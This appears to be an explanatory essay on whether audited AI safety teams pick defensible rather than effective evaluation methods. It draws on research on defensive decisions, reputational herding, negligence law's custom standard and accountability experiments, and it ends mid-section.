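# Choosing defensible over effective safety methods when work is audited

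## What makes a method defensible, and when that differs from effective

Defensive decision making means choosing an option that one believes is second best because it offers protection from blame if things go wrong. It can arise wherever someone else will judge the work afterwards, and researchers have studied it mostly among doctors and managers. Outside auditors have begun to examine safety work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so defensive decisions could arise there too.

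Suppose a safety team at one of these companies has ten days to find out whether a new AI model would help a user break into computer networks. The team knows two tests but has time to run only one. The old test is a fixed set of questions with a pass mark. The new one runs automated attacks on the model and alters them after each failure, and the engineers believe it finds more faults. But the auditor who comes in the spring has a form for the old test, with spaces for the score and the pass mark, and would not know what to do with results from the new one.

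A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Developers' technical safety work divides roughly into alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, such as training it on human ratings of its answers, and assessment methods, which measure what it can do or tends to do. Both of the team's tests are assessment methods. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what safeguards they apply. Twelve companies had one in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is narrower than a framework. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that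 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer may be an auditor, an inspector, a regulator, a court or a company's own board. Any of them can check whether staff carried out a safety step, whether they did it properly, and whether it worked. These checks take very different amounts of work, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the next.

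Homewood and colleagues give a mock example that shows how a defensible method can differ from an effective one. The objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company releases the model. It has five yes-or-no controls: two named staff monitor the safety case, the on-call engineer has an escalation protocol, product managers have a system for sorting user feedback, someone reviews the threat model every quarter, and the team meets after each release. A company could meet all five even if its safety case stopped being accurate months ago. Another company could keep its safety case accurate with automated tests that run every night, but fail because it has none of the five controls.

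The other mock example from Homewood and colleagues grades how well a company does something, on a five-level scale adapted from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The commitment is to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. At level two, the company has described its forecasting process and repeats it. At level three, it consistently follows a full description of the process, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. Level four adds measures of forecast accuracy, and only level five requires the forecasts to be good, with a score that a reviewer can recalculate. Homewood and colleagues note that the target is often level three, so a company could meet its target and count as compliant before anyone had compared a forecast with what happened.

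The paper deliberately limits itself to compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its own framework. It separates these from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. It also warns that compliance reviews can turn into box-ticking where a company's commitments are vague.

People can be held accountable for how they did the work (process accountability) or for its results (outcome accountability). Checks that a step was done, and done properly, are a form of process accountability. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), a study of managers in public administration, makes a decent argument for favoring process. It recommends rewarding good process because a sound decision can still turn out badly and the decision maker does not control the result. But good process here means basing decisions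 on the best evidence available, which requires much more than completing a form.

For frontier AI, the outcome that matters most is a rare disaster, so a reviewer cannot judge a safeguard by waiting to see whether one happens. The reviewer can still test the safeguard by attacking it. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing in computer security, where testers look for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together instead of confirming that documented requirements are in place. This kind of testing requires a reviewer with considerable skill.

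A defensible method is one whose use is easy to justify to a reviewer, whatever its effect on safety. Established methods usually qualify because they are in common use and have accepted documentation and known pass criteria. A novel method has either no settled criteria or no record that reviewers recognise. Defensible methods are often effective too. For example, a test with a long record of catching faults is easy to justify because of that record. But a reviewer in a hurry may mistake a long record of use for a long record of catching faults.

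Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in recognised practice. Standards of care for AI are unsettled, and an audit can document in advance that a company deploying a system acted reasonably. Without one, the parties would argue about this after harm occurred. This gives a recognised method an advantage over an unrecognised one, regardless of what either detects.

Frontier developers have had few reviewers so far. Brundage and colleagues, describing the field as of December 2025, report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release, and that METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside evaluators, they add, had only the access of an ordinary user. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House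 accord under which an internal team and an outside auditor should both check each company's controls and a board committee should oversee them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* (2026) notes that it has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (December 2026). Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written their own rules.

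Who does the audit will affect which methods are defensible. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and rate AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. If they are right, an accounting firm working alone could confirm that the team in the example ran the old test and filed the score, but would struggle to judge whether the new test was any good. An evaluation firm might readily accept the new test, which is one reason Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two kinds of firm.

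### When a choice is defensive

Artinger and colleagues define a defensive decision as one in which a manager ranks one option as best for the organisation but deliberately takes the second-best option for protection against negative consequences. A manager who takes the safe option and thinks it best is not deciding defensively, nor is one who takes a worse option out of laziness. Their standard example is a manager who has already made up her mind but hires consultants anyway, so that she can blame them if the plan fails.

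Choosing a method because it is defensible is different from disliking risk. Artinger and colleagues describe investment managers before the 2008 financial crisis who bought an asset they thought was overvalued because everyone else was buying it. This protected the managers from blame but increased the firm's risk. Similarly, an AI safety team could choose a familiar test to reduce its own exposure to criticism, while the company releases a model with a fault that a less familiar test would have found.

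Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, use a slightly different definition. They describe the defensive option as less effective and say that defensive decisions are never in the organisation's best interest. That seems too strong. A decision is defensive because the chooser believes another option is better, and that belief can be wrong. If engineers think their new test is better than the old one but it is actually worse, a team that runs the old one purely to please the auditor will find more faults than a team that runs the new one. Showing that defensive decisions cause harm therefore requires evidence about the methods themselves, as well as a count of the decisions.

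### Other reasons to keep an established method

The old test may work better. The engineers who built the new one are not neutral judges of it, and a colleague who disagrees with them may be right.

A less obvious reason is that the team knows how the old test fails. Suppose it misses attacks that take many steps, and a separate check covers those. The new test might find more faults in total but have gaps that nobody has identified. A careful engineer could believe that the new test finds more faults and still judge that the old test and the separate check together protect better. So whether running the old test in the opening example would be defensive depends on which choice the team believes is best for safety overall, not on which test it believes finds more faults.

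Weak evidence for a new method can also justify not switching to it. Medicine offers a rough idea of how often a promising novelty turns out to be an improvement. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) examined 51 publicly funded British trials with 85 main comparisons between a new treatment and a control. The new treatment did better in 61% of comparisons (confidence interval from just under 50% to about 72%), but its advantage was statistically significant in only 19%. These figures support someone who wants more than a few encouraging results before switching. They give less support to a general preference for older methods, since the control was significantly better in just 5% of comparisons. Treatments are not safety tests, though, and those that reach a large trial have usually survived earlier ones, which most novel AI methods have not.

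Switching also takes money and time. Staff must learn the new test, engineers must rebuild tools around it, and the company can no longer compare this year's model with last year's. Inertia can also keep a method in place, and people confuse it with defensiveness even when describing themselves. When Artinger and colleagues invited the 950 managers in their survey to give examples of defensive decisions, some gave examples that didn't involve avoiding blame. One described keeping a poor outside IT contractor because nobody had made the effort to find another, and other examples came down to a shortage of staff.

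### Telling the reasons apart

In all of these cases, an outsider sees only that the team ran the old test. The cases differ in what the team privately thinks and what would change its mind.

| Why the team keeps the old test | What it privately ranks best for safety | What would make it switch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection (a defensive decision) | The new test | Protection from blame, or a reviewer who accepts the new test |
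| The old test works better | The old test | Results that show the new test doing better |
| The old test's failures are known | The old test, even if the new one finds more faults | A record of what the new test misses |
| Switching is costly | The new test, if it cost nothing to adopt | Money, staff or time |
| Evidence for the new test is weak | Neither, with any confidence | A fair comparison of the two |

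The most direct evidence that a choice is defensive is a private ranking that contradicts it. One way to find that ranking is to ask people what they would choose for themselves. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic did this in *On defensive decision making*, a study conducted in early 2010 with 80 general practitioners in Spain and 80 of their patients. Some doctors chose between a risky and a conservative treatment for a patient, others predicted what the patient would choose, and every doctor also chose for themselves. Doctors were more conservative for their patients than for themselves, and 93% mentioned fear of legal consequences when explaining their decisions. The gap alone would not prove much, because people may choose differently for somebody else even when there is no risk of a lawsuit. The doctors' stated reasons make defensiveness a more likely explanation, to the extent that people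 can be trusted to report their own motives. For the safety team, the equivalent is to find out which test it would run if no outsider would ever read the report.

Direct questions can also fail to measure whether people chose an option other than the one they preferred. Marx-Fleck and colleagues built a questionnaire scale for defensive decision making, and one of its two dimensions is avoidance, defined as trying to avoid risky or uncertain decisions or pass them to someone else. An employee could score high on avoidance without ever having preferred a different option. Motives are also hard to separate in work that depends on judgement, because a clinician who wants to avoid a complaint will often order the same blood test as one who wants to avoid harming the patient. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 interview-based and similar studies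 of clinicians and found that decisions one person regards as defensive may look like appropriate caution to another.

Written records are unlikely to help much either. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep things from reviewers, and that evidence that a company knew about a possible harm and didn't respond could support a negligence claim. An engineer who knows this will not write down that the team ran the old test while thinking the new one was better, so an investigator can learn very little from the absence of such a note.

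The other kind of evidence is a choice that changes when scrutiny changes, for example when a company starts to face audits or a reviewer begins to accept a second method. But such a change doesn't always mean that people are protecting themselves. If the new test needs three weeks of extra paperwork to satisfy the auditor, the team may drop it because it doesn't have the time. Scrutiny caused that choice, but more staff would reverse it. People may also think harder when they expect to explain themselves; Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance in anticipation of an audit. An engineer who gives up the new test after hearing about the audit may have reexamined her evidence and found it weak. Scrutiny may also add documentation without changing the method. More documentation was the change that clinicians mentioned most often in the studies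 that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, well ahead of any particular treatment. A team that runs the new test and writes forty pages to justify it has done extra work but kept the better method.

An experiment could address most of this by using both kinds of evidence. Engineers would rank the two tests anonymously before learning who will review their work. Some teams would then get a reviewer who accepts either test, and others a reviewer who knows only the old one. Both groups would have the same time and staff for paperwork, and everyone would rank the tests again after choosing one. Among teams that still rank the new test higher, if those whose reviewer accepts either test run it and the others drop it, self-protection is the most likely remaining explanation.

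## Why later judgement can favour the conventional choice

A safety team can believe in its new test and still have a private reason to run the old one. A small cost model shows how. Say that a test fails when it misses a dangerous fault and the fault later harms someone. The expected private cost of choosing a method is then

a + pL

where a is the expected cost of reviewers' objections to the method, p is the chance that it fails, and L is the penalty that the chooser suffers if it does. The penalty might be a lawsuit, a lost job or a worse reputation. Harm to other people affects the total only through L.

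| | Established method | Novel method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of objections (a) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chance of failure (p) | 4% | 2% |
| Penalty for failure (L) | 10 | 30 |
| Expected private cost (a + pL) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

These numbers are invented and in arbitrary units. The novel method fails half as often, but the chooser's personal loss is 0.7 instead of 0.4, so anyone who considers only their own losses will pick the established method. Over a thousand uses, that choice leads to about 40 failures instead of 20.

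If a stays at 0.1, the chooser prefers the novel method once its penalty falls below 15, because 0.1 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.4. With no objections, the limit would be 20, twice the penalty for the established method. When a is zero, the chooser prefers the novel method as long as the ratio of its penalty to the established method's is smaller than the ratio of the established method's failure rate to its own. A slightly higher penalty can therefore discourage a small improvement. The chooser would reject a method that cut failures from 4% to 3.5% if its penalty were above about 11.4, even if no reviewer objected to it.

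The example depends on reviewers punishing a novel method's failure three times as hard as a conventional method's. Economists and lawyers have given different explanations of why they might.

### Being wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own, which is called reputational herding. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment that will turn out either well or badly, and the second sees the first's decision before choosing. Each manager is either skilled or unskilled, but nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, about the investment, which is informative if the manager is skilled and noise if not. The managers care only about employers'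 opinion of them, which employers revise after seeing both decisions and the result.

Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes, since a surprise that misleads one will often mislead another. Unskilled managers don't tend to agree in this way, so when two managers disagree, employers have more reason to suspect that at least one is unskilled.

Some more invented numbers show how this produces an unequal penalty. Suppose half of managers are skilled and half of investments pay off. Skilled managers get the right signal 80% of the time and always get the same signal as each other, while unskilled managers might as well toss a coin. The first manager invests. If employers assume that the second manager followed her own signal, they will estimate her chance of being skilled as follows:

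| Second manager's decision | Investment pays off | Investment loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Invests too | 65% | 46% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% |

Employers initially rated her at 50%. Her rating falls by 4 points if she and the first manager are both wrong, and by 37 if only she is. Suppose her signal is bad and the first manager's was good. Success and failure are then equally likely, so she can expect a rating of about 56% if she invests and 33% if she declines. She therefore invests, even though the owners would want her to decline if a failed investment loses more than a successful one earns. Employers who realise she is copying the first manager will learn nothing from her choice and leave her rating at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

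A team that misses a fault with the new test is in a similar position to the manager who was wrong alone, whereas a team that misses it with the old test can point to competent people elsewhere who did the same. The comparison is loose, because the managers in the model choose an investment, not a method for evaluating one. But the model also gives a reason to be wary of established methods, since the second manager copies whatever the first one did, and the first may have been unskilled.

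Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required skilled managers to share some of their mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, found that this holds only in a special case, where a manager learns nothing about her own skill from her signal alone. The numbers above fit that case, so if skilled managers made their mistakes independently, the second manager would expect the same rating from either decision. But if 60% of investments paid off instead of 50%, a second manager with a bad signal would expect a rating of 48% from investing and 42% from declining, so she would copy the first manager even though skilled managers' mistakes were independent.

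People also copy each other for a reason unrelated to reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast reputational herding with statistical herding, in which investors who care only about profit follow earlier investors because the earlier choices carry more information than their own signal. Similarly, a safety team might adopt a test because it assumes that some of the thirty other teams using it must have checked it, and that would not be a defensive decision. A whole field using one test is therefore poor evidence that anyone in it is afraid of blame.

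The penalty for being wrong alone probably also varies between people. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which decision makers with strong reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and lose less after a bad outcome. If this applies to safety work, a respected evaluator could try an unfamiliar test at less personal risk than a newcomer.

### The custom standard

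Courts can penalise an unconventional choice more than a conventional one without judging anyone's talent. In a negligence case, a court may assess whether the defendant took reasonable care by using a custom standard, which compares the defendant's conduct with what others in the field usually do. A defendant who followed the usual practice can then cite it as a defence, while one who departed from it has to explain why.

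The best-known American ruling on custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts could have warned them, but the tugs' only receivers belonged to the masters and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what most others did. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

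The case was easier than that principle suggests. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he did not have to overrule a settled practice. The evidence that a radio would have helped was also unusually good. Four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable. An engineer asking a court to condemn an old safety test would rarely have such a strong case.

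*The T.J. Hooper* can raise the penalty for keeping an old method, but it does not protect someone who adopts a new method that then fails. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, focus on that second person and argue that when courts rely on custom, they tax innovators and subsidise those who copy conventional technology.

Parchomovsky and Stein's main example is a physician called Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients, compared with 5% for the customary one, and costs the same. They think it quite possible that physicians who use the customary method would defeat every lawsuit, while those who use Jane's would have to pay whenever it failed. In the cost model, the customary method would then have a penalty of zero, so no new method could compete on private cost unless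 it never failed.

They argue that rules of evidence strengthen this bias toward conventional precautions. Under *res ipsa loquitur*, a court may infer negligence from an unusual accident caused by something under the defendant's exclusive control. Using conventional precautions keeps an accident from counting as unusual, but using novel ones does not. When the precautions were novel, the plaintiff can therefore reach a jury without identifying any careless act, which pressures the defendant to settle. Many state courts also follow the Frye doctrine, which excludes expert testimony outside scientific or technological consensus, so a defendant who used a new method may be unable to call the experts who understand it.

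Parchomovsky and Stein expect this to hinder smaller improvements and inventions that are expensive to develop, but not to stop large improvements. They also expect inventors to refine conventional technology instead of replacing it. Their argument is based on legal doctrine, not on measurements of how liability affects medical practice and invention.

*The T.J. Hooper* and Jane's example support different conclusions, so it matters how courts usually rule. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) collects 107 reported American cases that discuss industry standards. It finds that complying with a standard was almost never conclusive and that failing to comply was rarely enough on its own to establish liability. Judges often treated a standard as a minimum, especially in dangerous industries. Parchomovsky and Stein, by contrast, say that courts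 presume negligence when a defendant departs from a safety custom. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) contradicts them more strongly, arguing that American liability rules accommodate innovators, partly because firms can avoid liability for risks of a new technology that nobody could have known about.

The survey suggests that the penalty in Jane's example is too lopsided for most fields, but its evidence is limited. It covers formal standards more than informal custom, and Hurwitz and Lu describe their sample as incomplete. They also disclose that they used ChatGPT to help find patterns in the cases and draft the analysis. More fundamentally, the survey misses cases that settle early, because they produce no judicial opinion, and pressure to settle is part of what Parchomovsky and Stein complain about. Medicine is a partial exception to the survey's findings, since Hurwitz and Lu agree that malpractice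 law defers heavily to established practice.

Knowing how courts rule might not be enough to predict what a safety team will do, because L in the cost model is the penalty that the chooser expects. An engineer who wrongly believes that departing from custom means losing in court has the same incentive to follow custom as one who is right. For AI, Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use early standards mainly as evidence and not as safe harbours, but a developer's lawyers may advise more caution than that prediction warrants.

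### When the incentive disappears or reverses

If penalties depended only on the harm done, both methods in the first example would carry the same L, assuming their failures are equally harmful. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty would still be 0.4 for the established method but only 0.3 for the novel one, so the chooser would pick the better method. Strict product liability comes fairly close to this, because it depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker was careful. Hurwitz and Lu report that in 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reaffirmed that makers cannot use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that a design is not defective under the state's risk-utility test. Other states admit such evidence.

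Equal penalties are not always enough to favour the novel method. In the example, they must exceed 5, because below that the objections outweigh the benefit to the chooser of failing less often. The threshold rises as failures get rarer. If the established method failed 0.4% of the time and the novel one 0.2%, a penalty of 10 would give private costs of 0.04 and 0.12 respectively, so the chooser would again prefer the established method. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to change that. For rare disasters, then, making reviewers easier to satisfy beforehand may do more than equal punishment afterwards, because the team is certain to face the spring audit but may never face the disaster.

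Another remedy is to make the usual method riskier for the person who chooses it. If the penalty for the novel method stays at 30, that person will switch to it once the penalty for the usual one exceeds 17.5. *The T.J. Hooper* tends to have this effect, as would the first of two reforms that Parchomovsky and Stein propose. This reform, "equalizing down", would remove custom's special status and have courts compare costs and benefits directly. The second, "equalizing up", would give innovations the status of custom and so lower the penalty for using them. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that custom has benefits, such as making decisions more predictable and protecting defendants from the whims of juries, but think the value of innovation is far greater.

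If reviewers punish laggards more than innovators, the incentive reverses, and fear of later judgement can help to spread a new technology, as it did with X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated their use in 1895, and many doctors were wary of them. Hurwitz and Lu recount that courts began admitting X-ray photographs in malpractice cases in 1897 and that using them soon became standard practice, if only because they were such powerful evidence. One piece of advice from the period was that surgeons should get an X-ray in difficult cases, even if mainly for their own protection.

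A reversed incentive can also go too far, because fear of looking outdated can produce defensive decisions just as fear of looking reckless can. If the established method carries a penalty of 30 and the novel one a penalty of 10, with a still at 0.1, the expected loss from the established method is 1.2. A novel method that failed 8% of the time, twice as often as the established one, would have an expected loss of only 0.9, and the chooser would adopt it.

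Robert Brundage, a lawyer familiar with suits against manufacturers, warns in *Getting Evidence of Industry Practice Admitted in Product Liability Litigation* (2020) that a company that introduces a life-saving feature will face lawsuits for not introducing it earlier, because the new feature can make the company look negligent for selling older products without it. An AI developer could face the same problem if a new test revealed a fault in a model it had already released, so a cynical manager might prefer not to run the test.

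All of these adjustments treat L as something that follows a failure. Reviewers who can measure results can do better by comparing the methods before anything goes wrong. In the AI example, a reviewer could plant known faults in a model and count how many each test finds. If the new test finds more, there is less reason to object to it, and the team has a record to show if a fault later gets through. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, though, so a reviewer would need to check that the comparison also holds for real faults.

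### When nobody knows the chance of failure

The cost model assumes the chooser knows the exact failure rates, but real teams have to estimate them. They can still use the model with the average of the failure rates they think possible, because the expected cost depends only on that average. However, the average may be much higher than the rate their engineers quote. Suppose the old test fails 4% of the time and the engineers say the new one fails 2% of the time, but the true rate is 8% if they are wrong. The new test is then better only if the engineers are more than two-thirds likely to be right. A team with less confidence in them should run the old test because it is safer, whatever the auditor thinks.

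People discount optimistic proposals. Rasmusen (1992) reports a survey in which 80% of respondents thought revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated, and 59% agreed that decision makers generally consider forecasts optimistic and adjust them. These were business forecasts, but engineers may overrate their own tests in the same way. Some choices that look defensive are probably this kind of discounting.

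Experience corrects a bad estimate slowly. By common statistical conventions (5% significance and 80% power), it takes about 1,100 uses of each method to distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 4%. A developer that releases a few major models a year will never collect that much data by counting failures after release. Even 50 uses without a failure don't rule out a 4% failure rate, since a method with that rate would produce the same result about 13% of the time.

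Part of the unequal penalty is reasonable, because the reviewer doesn't know the failure rate either. If a reviewer thinks the new test is equally likely to have a failure rate of 2% or 8%, a single failure should shift the odds to four to one in favour of 8%. One more failure of a method with thousands of recorded uses would barely change anyone's estimate. So it is reasonable to lose more confidence in a novel method after it fails, but less reasonable to punish the person who chose it without that information.

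The incentive can also keep the failure rate unknown. In *Anti-Herding Regulation*, Ayres and Mitts (2015) point out that herding can slow the production of information, and that people have too little reason to leave the herd because others share the benefits of what they would learn. A team that tries the new test risks being wrong alone, while every other team learns from the result. If all the teams run the old test, the evidence for the new one stays weak, and each team can truthfully give that as its reason for not switching. Requiring everyone to use the new test might not solve this. Ayres and Mitts argue that mandates tend to replace one herd with another, and a field that runs only the new test would learn little about whatever comes after it.

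## How people choose when they must justify their process

The cost model shows why people might protect themselves, but not how often they do. To estimate this, Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. The researchers first explained what a defensive decision is and told the managers that such decisions are frequent in organisations. Each manager then reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

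### What the survey can show

A manager's answer depends on how she understood the question, what she remembers and what she is willing to admit. Artinger and colleagues think managers underreport defensive decisions, in which case the true figure is higher than 2.5.

Other features of the survey could have inflated the average. Telling people that a practice is common makes it easier to admit, but also hints at the expected answer. A decision can have a defensive component, such as an extra memo for the file, and still be the one the manager thought best. Some managers also seem to have misunderstood the term "defensive decision making". Of the 386 who gave an example, 88 described something the researchers did not count as defensive. If managers made the same mistake when counting their own decisions, the average is too high.

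It is also unclear how well the 950 respondents represent their colleagues. The invitation was emailed down through six levels of management, and each manager decided whether to forward it. Artinger and colleagues estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers, and suspect that those who expected embarrassing answers were less likely to pass it on. The survey is decent evidence that defensive decisions were common in this organisation, but not that a quarter of important decisions at AI companies are defensive.

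Of the 298 examples in which managers did describe defensive decisions, 35% were about avoiding conflict, usually with peers or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. To avoid a confrontation, one manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, and some of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal candidate over a better external one because superiors insisted. Unlike most doctors, most of these managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively. So the survey mostly measured fear of people the managers dealt with every day, rather than fear of a later reviewer. A safety engineer might drop her new test because her boss is tired of hearing about it, and changing the auditor's form would not fix that.

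Artinger and colleagues also examined blame culture by asking managers to rate eight statements about their teams, including whether the first response to an error is to search for the person responsible, and whether someone who makes an error would be well advised to hide it. Managers whose teams handled failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation between managers). Managers who spoke up more to their own superiors also reported slightly fewer (−0.15).

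Managers rated their teams and counted their own defensive decisions in one sitting, so a bad mood about work might have made both answers gloomier. The link with blame culture remained after a statistical adjustment for job satisfaction, so mood is less likely to be the whole explanation. But managers who often decide defensively may also help to create a culture of blame, and Artinger and colleagues accept that only an experiment could show which causes which.

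### What changes when someone has to answer for a choice

Psychologists have run many experiments on accountability, but few on blame culture itself. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 accountability experiments published between 1970 and 2016. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) describes one that resembles the choice between an old and a new safety test. Participants judged whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The researchers varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their judgement.

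Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. If a drug that was not yet on sale had moderate or high risks, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They did this despite considering the problem in more complex ways than other participants.

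Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion and fear of blame, which reinforce each other when a change would harm identifiable people. This could add to the unequal penalty in the cost model, because victims can blame a decision to switch tests, whereas a team that keeps the old test may have made no decision to blame. Tetlock and Boettger also note that a choice that looks irrational in one ethical framework can be reasonable in another. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could sincerely reject the drug. The experiment therefore shows that accountability can make people favour the status quo, but not that they acted against their own beliefs.

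Accountability can also push people away from established practice, depending on what they have to answer for. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, asked people to learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues. Process accountability led participants to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far from them.

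Abandoning a good rule and keeping one that has stopped working are both errors, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. Someone who overrules it at random in 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time, someone who still follows it will do worse than someone who does the opposite. A safety team may keep a test after it has stopped working if it answers for its process, or abandon a good test after a single unlucky miss if it answers for results.

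Group culture also matters. In two further studies, Patil and colleagues found that process accountability led to excessive conformity less when group norms focused on the self, and outcome accountability led to excessive deviation less when norms focused on others. Patil (2014), in *Systemic incongruity*, had similarly found in two laboratory experiments that people made fewer errors of both kinds when process accountability was paired with individualist values or outcome accountability with collectivist values. If this holds outside the laboratory, a procedural audit would entrench the old test most at a company that already values agreement.

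### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most accountability experiments last a single session, which leaves people little time to learn. One ran much longer, from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Researchers recruited 1,850 people, most of them graduates, to answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could update them until each question closed.

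Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course, which taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Outcome accountability scored people only on accuracy. Process accountability left accuracy out of the score, basing half of it on behaviour that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful trained raters judged each person's written reasoning to be. Hybrid accountability gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

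The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance to an event and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but states f, the score they should expect is

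2[q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²]

which is lowest when f equals q. An exaggerated or timid forecast will therefore do worse on average than the forecaster's real opinion.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the result. They also had other forecasters read the written reasoning and recorded how often it led them to change their own forecasts:

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | How often reasoning changed a reader's forecast |
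|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The gap in accuracy is real but modest. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the correct answer a 63% chance would score 0.28, and someone who always gave it 59% would score 0.33. Among individual forecasters, rather than group averages, the gap was only about 0.02, and it disappeared on an alternative measure of accuracy.

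The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, but individuals in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions. The outcome group pulled ahead on questions later in the season. In the group averages, its lead also grew while each question was open. This looks more like slower learning under process accountability than immediate harm.

Forecasters who reported using the habits from the course were more accurate in all three groups, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. The habits may help people who are trying to be accurate more than people who are trying to look diligent. Alternatively, keen forecasters may both use the habits and forecast well, in which case rewarding the habits wouldn't make anyone keener.

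Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. People who had to justify their reasoning wrote explanations that more often persuaded readers to change their forecasts. Of those changes, 85% improved accuracy, whichever group wrote the explanation. This benefit could matter as much as the small loss of accuracy if AI developers are to learn from each other's safety work.

The groups differed in the feedback they received as well as in what they were accountable for. People under outcome accountability received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People under process accountability learned how the questions turned out but saw the breakdown of their own accuracy only after the season ended. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better feedback. If so, a company could recover part of that advantage by tracking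 the accuracy of its own tests, even if its auditor checks only procedure.

A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.41. This is weak evidence that any accountability is better than none, because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random. Its members had responded to media coverage and faced fewer entry requirements, and they received neither the course nor any feedback. The missing course probably explains little of the gap, since people under outcome accountability who had not taken it scored 0.27, but the recruitment and the lack of feedback could explain a good deal of it.

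### Why older experiments favoured process

Earlier laboratory work often found that process accountability improved judgement. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists several studies in which people who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly and gave probabilities that better matched how often things happened. It also cites *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) on the relative benefits of process accountability. That review covers a large literature on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

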